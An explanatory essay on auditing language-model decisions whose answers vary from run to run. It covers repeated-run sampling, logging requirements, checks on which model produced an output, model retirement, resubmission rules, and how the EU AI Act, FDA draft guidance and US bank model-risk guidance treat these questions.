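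A perfect replay shows what happened, but not how close the case was to going the other way. With the original seed, the model rates the chest-pain file non-urgent in every replay, although 70% of seeds would have produced "urgent". Another patient's file might get "non-urgent" from 99% of seeds, and its replay would look the same. The first patient's family can complain about an unlucky seed, but any complaint about the second case has to be about the model's judgement, because almost every seed would have given the same answer.

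### Auditing the distribution

Running each file through the model many times shows the difference between these two patients, and it works with models that have no seed or temperature setting. A hundred reruns of the chest-pain file would give an estimate of 70%, plus or minus 9 points, for the share of "urgent" ratings.

Repeated runs are also better than a single replay for testing whether a particular fact decided the case. If the family suspects that the patient's race affected the rating, an auditor can change the race in the file and compare how often the model returns "urgent" for each version. A single replay of the edited file could mislead the auditor, because under a fixed seed even an edit that barely changes the probabilities can change the decision.

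Rerunning the model to see how often it gives each answer is weaker evidence about what happened on the day. Suppose the log shows "non-urgent", but all of 300 reruns return "urgent". The model probably gives "non-urgent" in fewer than 1% of runs. Someone may have altered the log or recorded the wrong settings, but the original run may also have produced the rare answer by chance.

The family asked about one decision, not about hundreds of runs that nobody acted on. A stored copy of the full output answers that question as well as a replay does, provided nobody has tampered with it. For most organisations, keeping the outputs and measuring how answers vary across repeated runs is probably a better use of money than exact replay. Replay makes more sense for an organisation that runs its own model, because it can rerun the file with the original seed and then with a hundred others.

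The auditor can measure the distribution of answers only while the model is still available. A hospital could therefore run a random tenth of its files ten extra times on the day of the decision and store the results. This would double the total number of runs, but a later auditor would have evidence even if the provider had withdrawn the model.

### What a record must hold

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
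|---|---|
| Exact input, including standing instructions and any documents the software added | A small change in the text can change the distribution |
| Exact model version | One product name can refer to different models on different days |
| Settings that the provider received, including temperature, seed, reasoning effort and output limit | Some services ignore a setting without returning an error |
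| Time, software and hardware, where known | Server load and different processors can change the output |
| Full output, before any program shortens or classifies it | Two quite different answers can end up with the same label |
| Every run, including failures and discarded answers | The chosen answer alone gives a false picture of the distribution |
| The rule that chose the final answer, and the date the organisation adopted it | Otherwise someone could have picked the answer after seeing the alternatives |

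The eating-disorder study is a good example of most of this. McCalla and colleagues published all the patient descriptions, their collection script, and the name, temperature, output limit and collection date for each model. They recorded each diagnosis verbatim before sorting the answers into four categories, so a reader who disagrees with the sorting can redo it.

The team's handling of failed requests shows why the log should include them. When a request timed out, the team ran the script again, and 14 of the 11,520 answers were still missing at the end. Such reruns are harmless if timeouts are unrelated to the diagnosis, which is likely for models limited to 50 tokens. But a model that reasons at length might time out more often on difficult cases, and the remaining answers would then over-represent its quicker runs. The effect on this study is negligible because only 14 answers are missing,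 but a busy hospital could lose many more.

A complete record of this kind contains a lot of private health information, and running a file ten times may produce ten sets of comments on the same patient. The hospital has to protect all of them and decide when to delete them.

### Confirming which model wrote an output

An insurer might log the name of an expensive model while using a cheaper one. Exact replay would expose this, but few commercial services allow it. An auditor with access to the claimed model can use a check that tolerates small numerical differences:

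1. Feed the recorded output back into the model.
2. At each position, calculate which token the model would choose after the recorded text up to that point.
3. Count how often that choice differs from the recorded token.

Unlike in an ordinary rerun, one token that rounding switches doesn't affect the rest, because the check always continues from the recorded text.

If rounding switches one token in 10,000, a genuine output of 5,000 tokens will contain an average of 0.5 mismatches. If a different model would make the same choice at 95% of positions, its output would contain about 250 mismatches. Above temperature 0, the auditor also needs the seed to apply the same random numbers to the scores. Without the seed, the auditor can only calculate how probable the text is under the claimed model, which is weaker evidence.

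The check needs the model's weights, so for a closed model only the provider can run it. It also needs the whole text, including any reasoning that the provider hides from customers. A one-word rating is far too short to identify a model.

The check also cannot reveal discarded runs, because the fifth of five attempts is as genuine as the first. To look for missing runs, an auditor could compare the number of runs in the log with the number of requests on the provider's bill.

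### When a provider retires a version

McCalla and colleagues lost access to two of their models during their study. In February 2026, they collected the answers from Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 a second time to correct the error in their temperature setting. Neither version was available when they later compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1, so the comparison covers only the other eight configurations, and the 97.5% agreement is not evidence about Claude. The paper came out in September 2026, so both versions became unavailable within eight months of the second collection.

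The two Claude models were also the only ones whose recorded names included a release date. The study's larger Mistral model was recorded as "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. A precise name lets an auditor establish which model gave an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will remain available.

Other researchers can still use the stored answers to check the study's findings on bias. But they can no longer find out whether a particular Claude diagnosis was the model's usual answer or an unlikely one, because the study sampled each diagnosis only once.

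Testing the replacement model doesn't show how consistently the old one answered. In NIST's terms, it measures reproducibility, not repeatability. If the new version rates the chest-pain file urgent in 95% of runs, the old version could still have done so in only 70%, or 20%.

An organisation that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy, but this helps less if the hardware changes, as D'Amario and colleagues found when they ran the same models on two computers. Customers of a closed model could negotiate a notice period before the model's retirement and use it to rerun disputed and high-risk cases.

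### Asking again until the answer changes

If a model approves an insurance claim in 20% of runs, someone who submits it five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval, because $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. Similarly, if the model approves a claim in 80% of runs, an employee of the insurer who wants to refuse it has a 67% chance of getting at least one refusal in five attempts.

If people can resubmit a claim until it is approved, a log that keeps only the last run of each claim will overstate the approval rate. Suppose 100 people have claims that the system approves in 20% of runs, and each person tries up to five times, stopping at an approval. About 67 of them will succeed, so the log will show a 67% approval rate. But they will have made about 336 runs in total, and 67 approvals in 336 runs gives the true rate of 20%.

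The table compares several rules for the same claim.

| Rule | Approved | Refused | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official run | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Up to five runs, stopping at an approval | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| One five-run vote | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| Up to five five-run votes, stopping at an approval | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Five runs, with any disagreement sent to a person | under 0.1% | 33% | 67% |

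**Counting only one official run** is the cheapest rule, and it gives everyone with the same claim the same odds. But an unlucky claimant is stuck with the result, so the insurer needs to offer an appeal to a person. If the software accepts a seed, the insurer should fix it before anyone sees an answer, for example by calculating it from the claim number. Otherwise an employee could try several seeds and keep the most convenient answer.

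Deciding each claim by a fixed number of votes makes the result depend less on luck. It discourages resubmission only if the first result is final, because a claimant with a 6% chance of approval on one submission has a 26% chance of being approved at least once in five.

Requiring a logged reason for every rerun is more flexible. An output that stops mid-sentence is a good reason to rerun the case, but "the reasoning looks weak" is a poor one because people look harder for weaknesses in answers they dislike. The insurer should list the acceptable reasons in advance and, where possible, have a program detect them before any employee sees the decision.

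New evidence is also a good reason to run a claim again, since it makes the claim a different case. A trivial edit, such as an extra comma, may change the answer but doesn't justify another run. An insurer that limits attempts should therefore count them per claim, not per exact text. A deterministic system needs this rule too, because a claimant who can edit the file could otherwise keep making trivial changes until the decision flips.

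**Sending unstable cases to a person** removes most of the reward for trying again, because a lucky approval leads to a review instead of a payment. It is also the most expensive rule, and it doesn't catch wrong answers that the model repeats on every run. For small claims, one final vote with a right of appeal seems adequate. The cost of review is easier to justify where a wrong decision could do serious harm.

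### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

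Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article doesn't define a significant change, which could matter a great deal for a product whose provider replaces the underlying language model every few months.

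Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so the provider has to work this out from the system's purpose and risks.

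Article 12 does not mention repeated runs, discarded answers, seeds or temperature, and it does not specify whether every run counts as an event. If every run does count, a complete log would include the discarded ones.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because they don't capture the unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight that cause many serious failures. This argument applies well to resubmission, since a log of five runs on one claim doesn't show whether the employee had planned a five-run vote or threw away four refusals.

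According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it should probably be longer for a hospital. Otherwise, a family that asks about a rating after a year would find no logs. Article 12 does not require anyone to keep the model itself available.

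Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The natural reading is that accuracy must not deteriorate over time. A model that is right 80% of the time every month would meet that requirement even if it made its mistakes on different patients in every run. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. A lawyer could argue that contradictory answers to the same file are such an inconsistency, but Article 15 doesn't require testing with repeated inputs or limit how often answers may change. It asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement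 methods, which could eventually include such a test.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

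Article 86's official start date was 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right it grants yet. An insurer that ran a claim five times and used the only refusal could hardly give a meaningful account of the system's role without disclosing the other four answers, but the article doesn't mention repeated runs or explicitly require this disclosure.

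### What US regulators expect

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closest to addressing run-to-run variance, because it refers to studies of repeatability and reproducibility (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The FDA also describes validation as establishing that a device can "consistently" meet its performance specifications.

Other parts of the draft would cover some of the records in the table above. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they chose any decision thresholds, how they calibrated the output, and whether they combined several models. If a device uses several models, the FDA suggests a diagram of how their outputs produce the final result. A manufacturer whose device combines repeated runs of one model by voting could reasonably describe the voting rule in the same place.

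When clinicians' judgements serve as the right answers in a test, the draft also asks manufacturers to assess how much each clinician's own judgements vary, how much clinicians differ from one another, or both. This is useful for auditing a language model, because the model can't be expected to match the clinicians' answers more closely than the clinicians themselves would on a repeat test.

None of this binds manufacturers. The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency's device centre still planned to issue a final version, but an FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list", the lower of its two priority levels.

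Bank supervisors have excluded language models from their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (17 April 2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the version that banks had used since 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools.

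The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It recommends testing models before use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, monitoring them afterwards and keeping adequate documentation. The same principles apply to models a bank buys from a vendor, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance doesn't mention running a model repeatedly on the same input, which is understandable because most traditional models would return the same number.

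The guidance's boundary could produce odd results. Two banks might automate the same lending decision, one with a language model and the other with a decision model such as Jev, which writes no text. The guidance arguably covers the second bank's model but not the first's, although the language model's answers are likely to vary more.

The guidance is optional, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG, the agencies also plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.
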